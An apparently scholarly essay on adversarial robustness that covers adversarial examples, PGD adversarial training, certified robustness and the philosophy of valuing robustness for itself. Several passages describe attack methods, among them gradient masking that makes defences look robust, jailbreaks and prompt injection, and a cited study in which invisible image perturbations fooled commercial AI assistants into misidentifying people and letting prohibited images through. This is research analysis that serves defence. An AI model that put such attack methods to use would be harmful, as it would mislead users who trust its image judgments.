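# Is adversarial robustness an end in itself? The arguments for it and what it costs

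## What adversarial robustness is, and what it means to value it for itself

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving right answers when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Early work dealt with spam that got past filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make the best image classifiers err, and it now covers language models too. In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues expected the literature to pass 8,000 papers by 2024. They also said that companies still deploy models that these attacks fool, and that few adopt the defences with the strongest guarantees.

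That leaves some doubt about what the work is for. Some researchers treat robustness as a goal in its own right. Others want it because it may lead to better features, to security or to safe advanced AI. Still others think it is good only in systems that deserve protection.

### One image case

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled correctly. For each photograph x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f give a label l of their choosing, so that f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. An optimisation algorithm found a close approximation to this r for every image they tried. In the examples they printed, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich", though a person could hardly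 tell it from the original. The average change was about 0.65% of the range from black to white. Szegedy and colleagues called these pictures adversarial examples, and the term now covers any input deliberately designed to make a model err.

The same paper has evidence that the errors depended on how the changes were designed, not just on their size. On handwritten digits, a network was still right 51% of the time under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable. Designed changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. So a model can have good corruption robustness (accuracy under changes nobody chose to cause errors, such as fog, blur or noise) and still fail badly against an adversary.

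### Defining and measuring robustness

Let F be a classifier, x an input and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. F is *locally robust* at x if

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

The double bars stand for a distance, which can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, taken over all the pixels together. The choice of distance is part of the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model a claim of robustness is usually either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker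 with no limits could swap the cat in the picture for a dog.

The definition doesn't require F(x) to be correct. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything is locally robust everywhere, but useless. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that small networks trained against strong attacks ended up like this, predicting one fixed class for every input. Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under the worst change found within the budget.

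Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, because nobody can try every possible change to an input. An evaluator instead runs an attack, which is a search for a change that causes an error. If the search fails, the input counts in the model's favour, although a better search might have found one. Mądry and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, show how much the bound depends on the attack. One network scored 87.3% on clean images. Against attacks with a budget of 8 brightness steps, the same network scored 56.1% for a one-step attack, 50.0% for a seven-step attack and 45.8% for a twenty-step attack.

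Published figures have often been too high for this reason. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

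Most attacks use the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes no decisions, but it can make the computed gradient round to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published model in roughly this condition, and dividing its scores by a constant let the attack work again. AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026), but Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, which even a long list of failed attacks doesn't quite show.

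### Training for robustness, and proving it

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked inputs that the procedure generates as it goes along. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label of x, and L for the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the data. Without the "max", this would be ordinary training.

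Projected gradient descent (PGD) gives an approximate answer to the inner problem. It starts from a random point within the budget around a picture, calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker raises the loss, and moves every pixel a small step in that direction. If the result is outside the permitted region, PGD replaces it with the nearest permitted picture. It then repeats the process from the new picture. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2, with a budget of 8. For the outer problem, training holds the attacked picture fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it, as in any other training. The weights will have changed by the next time the picture is used, so PGD has to build a new attack.

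Part of the justification for this method is Danskin's theorem, which shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst point is a correct guide for the outer problem. Neural networks are not smooth in the required sense, and seven steps don't find the exact worst point, so the theorem doesn't prove that the method works. The rest of the evidence is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and kept arriving at almost the same loss, which suggested that gradient-based attacks had little more to find. They conceded that rare, much worse points might exist. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures (the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training), and researchers disagree about whether that loss is unavoidable.

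Certified robustness is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a given input, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. Suppose a network's score for "cat" exceeds every other score by at least m, and we can prove that none of these leads shrinks by more than K per unit of distance the input moves. Then no change smaller than m/K can alter the answer.

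Mangal and colleagues define a certifier as a procedure that returns 1 or 0 for an input, and call it *sound* if it returns 1 only where the model is locally robust. A *complete* certifier returns 0 only where an adversarial example exists. Complete certification of deep networks is NP-complete, so in practice the known methods scale poorly to large ones. An incomplete certifier may return 0 because it failed to find a proof. The share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a sound certifier returns 1 is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the model's accuracy under the best attack is an upper bound.

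*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a certification method that scales better. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the answer that the underlying classifier gives most often. The resulting classifier provably gives the same answer for any input within a certain ℓ2 distance of the original. Because the calculation relies on samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and the sampling is slow enough that researchers typically test on 1% of the validation pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection. A certificate also covers only changes within its budget, as measured by its own distance. Rotating the picture, or putting a sticker on the object before photographing it, may change the input by much more than that.

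This framework fits language models poorly. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model do what it was trained to refuse; a prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, to redirect it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an attack on an image classifier has to start from an original picture, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. Closeness to the original stands in for "still a cat". A jailbreak needs no original, because the model should never give out the harmful material, whatever the prompt. The attacker may therefore use role-play, very long inputs or plain persuasion, and no ε limits the search or defines a region for a certifier to cover. Automated search can't be relied on to find the worst case either, since human attackers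 still did better than the algorithms. A model that refuses every request is the counterpart of the classifier that always answers "cat".

### Final, instrumental and constitutive value

To value something for itself is to give it *final* value, which is value for its own sake. The pleasure of a warm bath has final value, since nobody needs a further reason to want it. A bus ticket has *instrumental* value because it helps bring about something else, and it is worth nothing if the trip is cancelled. A thing has *constitutive* value when it is a necessary part of something valued. For example, keeping a friend's secrets is part of friendship rather than a way to produce one later, so a person who stopped would already be less of a friend.

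Suppose that nobody will ever attack a certain classifier, and that making it robust would improve nothing else about it. Anyone who thinks the robust version is still better gives robustness final value. Someone who cares only about security should see no improvement.

A defender of constitutive value would probably object to the question, arguing that the fragile version doesn't understand what it is classifying. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early hint of this view when it took the first results to suggest that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts". If understanding what a cat is includes still recognizing one after a change nobody can see, then robustness is part of that understanding.

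But the same results also fit a weaker reading, in which the errors are only a symptom of poor understanding. Adversarial training might then remove the errors without much improving the model's grasp of cats, whereas if robustness is part of understanding, a model that becomes robust has gained some of the understanding it lacked. Carlini and colleagues list measuring progress towards human-level abilities among the reasons to study robustness, and that reason values robustness as a means.

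The phrase "an end in itself" can also mislead, because people often pursue a target without valuing it for itself. A runner may train for years to take a minute off a time without thinking the minute matters in itself. Surveys can count how often researchers name robustness among their values, but the count won't show whether they value it for itself or for what it helps achieve.

### Three questions and Olsson's distinction

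Arguments about robustness also tend to conflate whether it is a good research problem, a good property of a model, and good for society. The answers can differ. Reliably withholding instructions for explosives would be a good property in a language model, but Rando and colleagues think researchers currently define the jailbreak problem too loosely to measure progress on it. If a government uses a face-recognition system to find dissidents, making the system harder to fool improves it but harms the dissidents.

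Catherine Olsson (2019) drew a distinction in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* that helps explain the confusion. An unsolved research problem is something nobody yet knows how to do. A real-world threat model describes a plausible attacker who has something to gain and the means to try. Olsson thought experts usually know the difference but journalists and policy people often miss it.

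Imperceptible changes to images, such as those that make a classifier label a cat as guacamole, were long the standard example of a problem that posed little threat. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, said in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that this "is not a real threat" but that it points to something fundamental about all such models. In his slides for *2021 attacks that matter* (2021), he wrote "I don't care if a defense is robust" and said he cares about learning something new. By that standard, a defence can fail and still be good research. Carlini and colleagues also doubted that real adversaries would have much financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs, although papers often use the example. An attacker who did want to do this could use a sticker, which doesn't need to be invisible to work.

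Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, argue that the practical side has since changed. People now ask AI assistants to check news photographs or compare products, and they assume the assistant sees the picture they see. An invisible change to the picture is harmful here because the user has no sign that the answer concerns a different image. Zhang and colleagues built their altered pictures on publicly available models, using methods known for about a decade, and the pictures also fooled commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make assistants misidentify people or let prohibited images through, success rates ran from 22% to 100% across six models. These were the researchers' own attacks, so they show that such attacks are possible and need few resources, but not how many people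 are using them.

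## The case for robustness as a goal in its own right

Many researchers write as though a robust model were always better than a fragile one, whatever people use it for. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) tried to find out how many do. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to include a statement on the ethical aspects and social consequences of their work, good and bad. Albert and colleagues searched the titles of that year's 1,918 accepted papers for strings such as "robust", "poison" and "attack", then checked the 154 results by hand. They kept 91 papers about attempts to interfere with a model, 88 of which contained a statement.

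The four authors themselves classified the statements. All four read the 16 papers the conference had chosen as spotlights, two of them read each remaining paper, and they discussed their disagreements. They found "robustness as a final value" in 62 statements, found it absent from 11, and couldn't judge the other 15. A common point in the 11 was that whether robustness is desirable depends on where people use the system.

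The survey is fair evidence that most of these authors took robustness to be good in any context, but it doesn't show how many valued it for itself. Albert and colleagues consider the first view a mistake, because some systems deserve to be attacked. The statements were short texts written to satisfy a rule, and 58 of the 88 mostly restated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. An author who never mentions that robustness could be bad may not have thought about it. The label is also broader than final value in the philosophical sense. Albert and colleagues applied it to the view that machine-learning systems should resist attack, and they noted that in such statements, authors often called robustness a prerequisite for "high risk" or "safety-critical" uses, which is an instrumental reason to value it.

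### Conceptual soundness

Mangal and colleagues argue for robustness without assuming an attacker. They call a model *conceptually sound* if it tends to use high-level features that people recognize as appropriate for explaining its answers. In their example, two classifiers both label a picture of a dog correctly, but one does so for a bad reason, because it has come to associate tennis balls with dogs. Given a picture of a cat with a tennis ball, that classifier answers "dog".

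The same thinking applies to adversarial examples. An attacker alters a photograph of a panda too slightly to change what it shows, yet the network now classifies it as a gibbon. The network must therefore be relying on something that isn't part of the concept of a panda, so it isn't conceptually sound. If that is correct, any conceptually sound network is robust to changes of this kind. Mangal and colleagues consider conceptual soundness essential for trusting any model, even one that otherwise performs well.

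By this argument, robustness is necessary for soundness but not sufficient. A tennis ball covers many pixels, so removing it changes a picture by far more than the usual perturbation budget allows. A network that uses tennis balls to identify dogs could therefore pass a local robustness test on every picture and still classify a cat pictured with a tennis ball as a dog.

A more serious problem is that the attacker's change might carry information about the label even though it is meaningless to us, so the premise that it is meaningless may be false.

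### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this possibility. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a picture is. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and that f averages zero over the data. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

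$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A *non-robust feature* predicts the label, but a small change to the input can make it predict the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any predictive feature, so it doesn't favor ears or tails over a faint pattern that predicts equally well.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with most of the non-robust features removed. They took a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and treated the values in its last internal layer as the features it used. For each training picture, say of a ship, they picked another training picture at random and altered it over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same values in that layer as the ship did. They saved the altered picture with the label "ship". Because the starting picture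 was random, whatever else remained in it should have been useless for predicting the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a network given only ordinary training.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way, with no attacks during training. They tested the networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and under attack, measuring the attack budget in ℓ2 distance.

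| Training pictures | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Built from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Built from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a fairly robust network when the images had been rebuilt to contain mainly robust features. This network was less robust than an adversarially trained one, but the control, also trained on rebuilt images, had almost no robustness. This suggests that the difference came from the features rather than from the rebuilding.

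Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They made a tiny adversarial change to each training picture so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different class, then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. When they chose the new classes at random, a network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

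In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Gabriel Goh objected that the tiny changes might also have shifted some robust features slightly towards the new label, and that the network could have learned from those. He found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy. But Ilyas and colleagues had also built a version in which each class always received the label of the next class on the list, so that every dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible features of these pictures would label real dogs as frogs. The network scored 43.7%, so much of what it learned must have come from patterns that people can't see. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the score was 64.4%.

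These results partly support the argument from conceptual soundness by confirming that ordinary networks rely on patterns no person would mention in explaining what a dog is. But they also undermine its premise, because the patterns carry real information about the label, so a network that uses them is doing what it was trained to do. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people chose the notion of similarity by which the altered picture counts as the same. On their view, training for robustness imposes a human preference about which features to use. They worked this out exactly for a simple problem with two bell-shaped clouds of data. As the perturbation budget grew, the classifier's measure of distance moved away from the one that best fitted the data and towards the one the experimenter had chosen.

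They did not claim to have explained every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that contain no useful features, so a network trained on them can't learn to classify ordinary pictures. The original argument still applies to those examples.

### Whether human perception is the right standard

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects these results with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far has been green, but every one has also been "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. The puzzle is why we should predict that later emeralds will be green rather than grue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice properties that had helped their ancestors survive. This gives us a practical reason to trust our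 sense of similarity, but it doesn't show that properties we fail to notice are any worse for making predictions. Buckner speculates that networks that predict how proteins fold may succeed partly by using such properties.

Buckner accepts that some useful patterns may be artifacts, produced by the method of observation, rather than real features of the world. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light was coming from, but the lens made it and it wasn't in the scene. Other patterns may be real but invisible to us, like the additional colours that many birds can see in each other's plumage. To tell the two kinds apart, Buckner suggests checking whether differently built networks find the same pattern, and whether acting on the pattern changes anything else. For example, he once had a visual migraine whenever he cycled through a certain forest in Germany. The migraine predicted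 the presence of the forest, but treating it with medicine would have had no effect on the forest.

The gap between people and machines may also be smaller than the standard examples suggest. Buckner describes experiments in which Zhou and Firestone showed people images that looked like nonsense but that networks classified with confidence. When asked to guess which label a computer would choose, the participants did well above chance for most of the images. One interpretation is that the networks capture what things look like but cannot separate this from what things are.

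The damage this does to the argument from conceptual soundness depends on the task. "Cat" is a human category, so human judgment seems a reasonable standard for finding cats in photographs. With proteins, the standard is the shape the molecule really takes. If a small change to the input makes a model predict a different shape when the real protein would keep the same one, the model is wrong, regardless of what a person would have noticed. A defender of robustness can therefore drop the appeal to human perception and ask only that a model's answer stay the same under changes that leave the true answer the same. The perturbation budget is then a guess about which changes meet that condition. It is a good guess for photographs, but in other fields it needs evidence.

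### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples, and the cause matters here. If fragility comes from having the wrong concept, curing it should improve the concept. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give an account of this kind. They collected samples of everything that a network confidently calls "cat" by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network gave "cat" a probability above 0.9. They then measured in how many independent directions the samples varied:

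$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along direction j. If all the variation lies along one line, d is 1, and if it is equal in every direction, d is the full number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. For real photographs of one class, d was about 10. For a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, it was about 3,060.

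So this network gives the label "cat" to a vast range of images that nobody would call a cat, including many that look like static. Salvatore and colleagues think this also explains adversarial examples, because if the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space of possible images, any photograph of a dog must lie very close to it. Across 18 networks, lower dimension was associated with higher robust accuracy, as they had predicted.

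The method may account for part of that pattern. Each sample starts as noise, and the search stops once the network is confident. A small change is enough to make a fragile network confident, so its samples probably keep most of the variety of the original noise. High dimension would then partly be another measure of fragility. Still, the network's confidence in images that look like static is hard to reconcile with the idea that it understands what a cat is.

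Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe a cause that doesn't require wrong concepts. Networks often store more features than they have dimensions to store them in, an arrangement known as superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction **v**ᵢ, with each direction of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

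$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, (\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are present in any one input, but an attacker can choose a combination of features that natural inputs never contain.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. Each input was a list of numbers that counted as evidence for various classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most total evidence. The network had to pass the input through a layer with too few dimensions (two dimensions for six classes, in one version), but it learned to answer more than 95% of cases correctly. The researchers calculated from the overlaps which small change would do the most damage, and ordinary attacks found almost exactly that change. The similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score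 about 0. Because the task has an exact rule, they could also confirm that the attacks hadn't changed the correct answer. They found signs of the same structure in image classifiers and present superposition as one sufficient cause among several.

Every number in the artificial task is genuine evidence, so the network uses nothing irrelevant, yet it still has adversarial examples. This casts doubt on the inference that a network relies on something outside the concept whenever a meaningless change alters its answer. Mangal and colleagues could reply that a network that counts evidence for a truck towards "cat" has a flawed concept of a cat. That reply is fair, but it comes close to making robustness part of the definition of soundness, in which case adversarial examples can't be independent evidence that a network is unsound.

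### Robustness as a scientific problem

Some researchers care about robustness because they want to know why networks fail. According to Carlini, the early work on adversarial examples in deep networks was about generalization, meaning how well a model copes with inputs it hasn't trained on, and a separate line of research dealt with security. His view that a defence is worth studying for what it teaches belongs to the older tradition of work on generalization. Zhanhao Hu, a postdoctoral researcher at UC Berkeley, argues in the blog post *Review and Outlook* that robustness is a "litmus test" for theories of learning, and that a theory is incomplete if it can't account for fragile models.

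Hu also thinks researchers lost sight of this. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Robust accuracy was useful as a sign that something was wrong with how networks learn, but researchers then began to train directly for a higher score. He thinks adversarial training is the only effective defence, but that researchers have learned almost nothing from it about larger changes, other kinds of change or language models. His post is a short personal essay with no data to support this, and researchers who report wider benefits from robust training would dispute it.

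Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the complaint some support. He counted over nine thousand papers in ten years, and said that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had hardly risen in the last four. He also showed how he broke a defence from a leading security conference. The defence's paper had reported that attacking the model made it more accurate, so Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the direction of the attack. The model's accuracy, 92% on clean pictures, fell to 5% under the reversed attack. Researchers did learn how to test defences properly from episodes like this, but that is a modest gain for the effort involved.

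On this scientific view, robustness research is valuable for the knowledge it produces. That is a good reason to do the research, but it makes robustness itself valuable only as a means to that knowledge.

### The classifier that always gives the same answer

A classifier that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust but useless, so robustness can't be the only thing worth wanting in a classifier. Someone who values robustness for its own sake can accept this and reply that robustness is one good among several, and that the constant classifier lacks another, accuracy. We can test this reply by comparing the constant classifier with one that picks an answer from the exact pixel values by some arbitrary rule, so that the slightest change to the image may change the answer. With ten equally common classes, both are right about 10% of the time. If robustness were good for its own sake,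 the constant classifier should be better in at least one way, but it is hard to see what that would be.

One response is to count only the inputs on which a model is both correct and certifiably robust. The constant classifier then scores only 10%. Mangal and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy under attack can't fall below its score if the true label never changes within the attack budget and inputs with different labels lie at least twice that budget apart. But the measure is then valuable for what it guarantees about correct answers, and robustness no longer counts as a separate good.

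Constitutive value fits the case better. If robustness matters as a part of understanding, it has no value in a classifier that understands nothing, just as keeping secrets isn't friendship between people who otherwise ignore each other. In a model that can distinguish cats from dogs, stable answers could be part of what makes its correct answers more than luck, even if nobody ever attacked it. But this argument requires us to value the model's understanding for its own sake, whereas Mangal and colleagues want conceptual soundness because it makes a model trustworthy. On their reasoning, robustness is part of a means to trustworthiness.

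If robustness is part of understanding, it may be only a small part. Salvatore and colleagues found that the most robust networks they tested still confidently accepted an enormous range of images that no person would accept. The images a network accepted began to match human perception only for the few classes with the lowest dimension.

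## The case for robustness as a way to learn better features

Adversarial training might be worth doing even for a model that nobody will attack, if it makes the model learn better features. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argue on these grounds, in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, that robustness is desirable as "a goal beyond the standard security and reliability context". Robustness is still a means to better features here, so the argument depends on what those features are good for and whether there is an easier way to get them.

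Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on non-robust features. The attack is designed to reverse these features before the picture reaches the network, so using them raises the loss. The network has to use features that a small change can't hide, such as the shape of an ear. People also overlook changes this small, so the network learns to ignore some of the same things people do. Engstrom and colleagues call this a *prior*, meaning an assumption the designer builds into training. They compare it with convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the picture.

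Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, discuss the related idea that adversarial training is the best possible form of data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training pictures). Adversarial training did raise clean accuracy when there were few training pictures, mainly on handwritten digits, but with more data it gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. They also proved that some such loss is unavoidable in one simple setting.

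### Gradients that people can read

Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affected a network's loss. For ordinary networks, the plots looked like noise. For adversarially trained networks, they followed edges and other features that a person would notice. The researchers also ran attacks that were allowed to change the images much more than the attacks used in training. On an ordinary network, the altered images looked like noisy copies of the originals, but on a robust network they often looked like real members of another class. The researchers judged these results by eye and called the experiments "only exploratory".

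Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measured the effect. Their standard was a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can estimate which direction to change a picture in to make it more probable. They compared that direction with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on the internal layers of AlexNet. LPIPS only approximates human judgments, though it agrees well with them on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose as networks became more robust, peaked at a moderate level of robustness and then fell. Accuracy dropped sharply in the most robust networks.

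Their explanation starts from the idea that realistic pictures form a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along the surface gives another realistic picture, whereas moving off it adds something like static. Suppose training penalizes the size of the gradient of the network's output f, with a weight λ. The quantity to minimize then has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,L + \lambda\,\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2\,\right]$$

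Here "on" and "off" refer to the parts of the gradient along the surface and away from it. The network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell a cat from a dog, so reducing that sensitivity raises the loss L. Reducing its sensitivity to static barely raises L, so training does that first. The remaining gradient points towards other realistic pictures. A heavier penalty also removes sensitivity that the network needs, which would explain the fall in accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues confirmed this pattern in experiments but say they have no rigorous proof that robust training must produce it.

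### Rebuilding and editing pictures

Engstrom and colleagues studied a network's *representation* R(x) of a picture x, meaning the values in its last internal layer. They took a starting picture x₁ and a target x₂ and searched for the change δ that brought their representations closest together:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

With an ordinary network, the altered picture still looked like the starting one, although its representation almost matched the target's. With a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the altered picture resembled the target. The same happened when the search started from random noise and when the target came from a class the network had never seen. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, the robust network had 92.39% clean accuracy and 81.91% robust accuracy, compared with 98.01% and 4.74% for the ordinary one.

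Small changes to the starting picture couldn't make the two representations match, which is expected because a robust network is trained to resist small changes. But matching them took changes much larger than those the network was trained to resist, which suggests that training had altered the representation more generally. Engstrom and colleagues could also edit photographs by raising a single value in the representation, which added stripes to an animal, for example, or red limbs.

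In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same property to generate pictures. They started with a random picture that had roughly the colours and layout typical of a class, then changed it to raise the classifier's score for that class. On ImageNet, their pictures had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. This score is higher for varied pictures that another classifier labels confidently. However, their pictures did much worse on Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, with 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better).

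Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their generated pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, including the one used to compute the Inception Score. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) supports this explanation. It found, in tests with 36 models, that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks fooled other networks more often than those made on ordinary networks. The high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that the pictures are realistic. It is still remarkable that the classifier behind them could produce recognizable objects when it was only 45% accurate.

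A network that learns to ignore the small changes people ignore may still not use the features people use. Santurkar and colleagues found that some of their robust classifiers told horses from zebras by the background instead of the animal. A small perturbation can't hide a background, just as it can't hide the tennis ball in Mangal and colleagues' example, so adversarial training doesn't discourage networks from using it. Robust networks can also do worse than ordinary ones in fog, which people handle fairly well.

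### Transfer to new datasets

Better features should also be useful for new tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained networks on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5 and reused them on 12 other image datasets. In their simpler test, they froze the network and trained only a new final layer. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network design, on six of the datasets.

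| New dataset | Ordinary training | ε = 0.05 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 83.78 | 92.86 | 94.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 63.13 | 77.14 | 79.43 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 39.71 | 41.83 | 39.32 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 88.95 | 90.26 | 91.07 | 87.43 |
| Food | 65.49 | 65.95 | 62.86 | 58.90 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 91.16 | 87.84 | 82.54 |

At a budget of 3, the network lost 13 points on ImageNet and gained 15 on CIFAR-10, so accuracy on the original task does not fully measure how useful the features are. But the same network did worse than the ordinary one on nine of the 12 datasets. On seven of them, the best budget was 0.1 or less, which protects against very little, and only one of those seven showed a gain of more than a point.

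Salman and colleagues report larger gains because they compare the best robust network of any size with the best ordinary one. On Food, these score 69.32% and 65.73%. Most of this difference comes from their widest network, which improved from 65.04% to 69.26% with a budget of only 0.01, while a network half as wide became slightly worse. A budget that small should have little effect, so the ordinary version of the widest network may have differed in some other way.

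They think the best budget depends on how much fine detail the task requires. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so enlarging them to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block, and the differences between classes become large enough for a robust network to use. Dog breeds, however, may differ in details that the network has learned to ignore. To test this, they shrank all 12 datasets to CIFAR size and enlarged them again. With the fine detail removed, large budgets now helped on most datasets, and ResNet-50's score on Food rose from 36.46% to 46.45% at a budget of 3.

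The gains were smaller when Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network for each dataset, which usually works better than freezing it. The best robust network scored 98.70% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.72% for the best ordinary one. On four datasets, the two were within 0.2 points of each other.

### Explaining a network's answers

Readable features could help explain why a network gave a particular answer. Researchers often study a feature by searching for a picture that activates it strongly. With ordinary networks, they usually have to steer this search towards natural-looking pictures, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network. Engstrom and colleagues got recognizable pictures from robust networks without steering.

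A clear image can still explain a model poorly. Srinivas and colleagues note that some popular methods produce striking images that hardly depend on the model. To check whether a robust network's gradient reflects what the network uses, they added the letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits, where it carried no information about the digit, and then put noise on either the digit or the letter. Both the ordinary and the robust network were less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the robust one. This supports the claim that a robust network's gradient reflects what it uses, at least on a simple task. In large collections of photographs, the background often helps predict the class, so even a perfect classifier's gradient may highlight most of the picture.

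### Large vision-language models

Many systems now build on models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with text by training on captioned images. CLIP can also do zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without further training, by comparing each image with the names of the classes.

Robust CLIP models also seem to have readable features. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes using them to reconstruct images from their representations and to generate images that match a text. The models were also effective at measuring how similar two images look.

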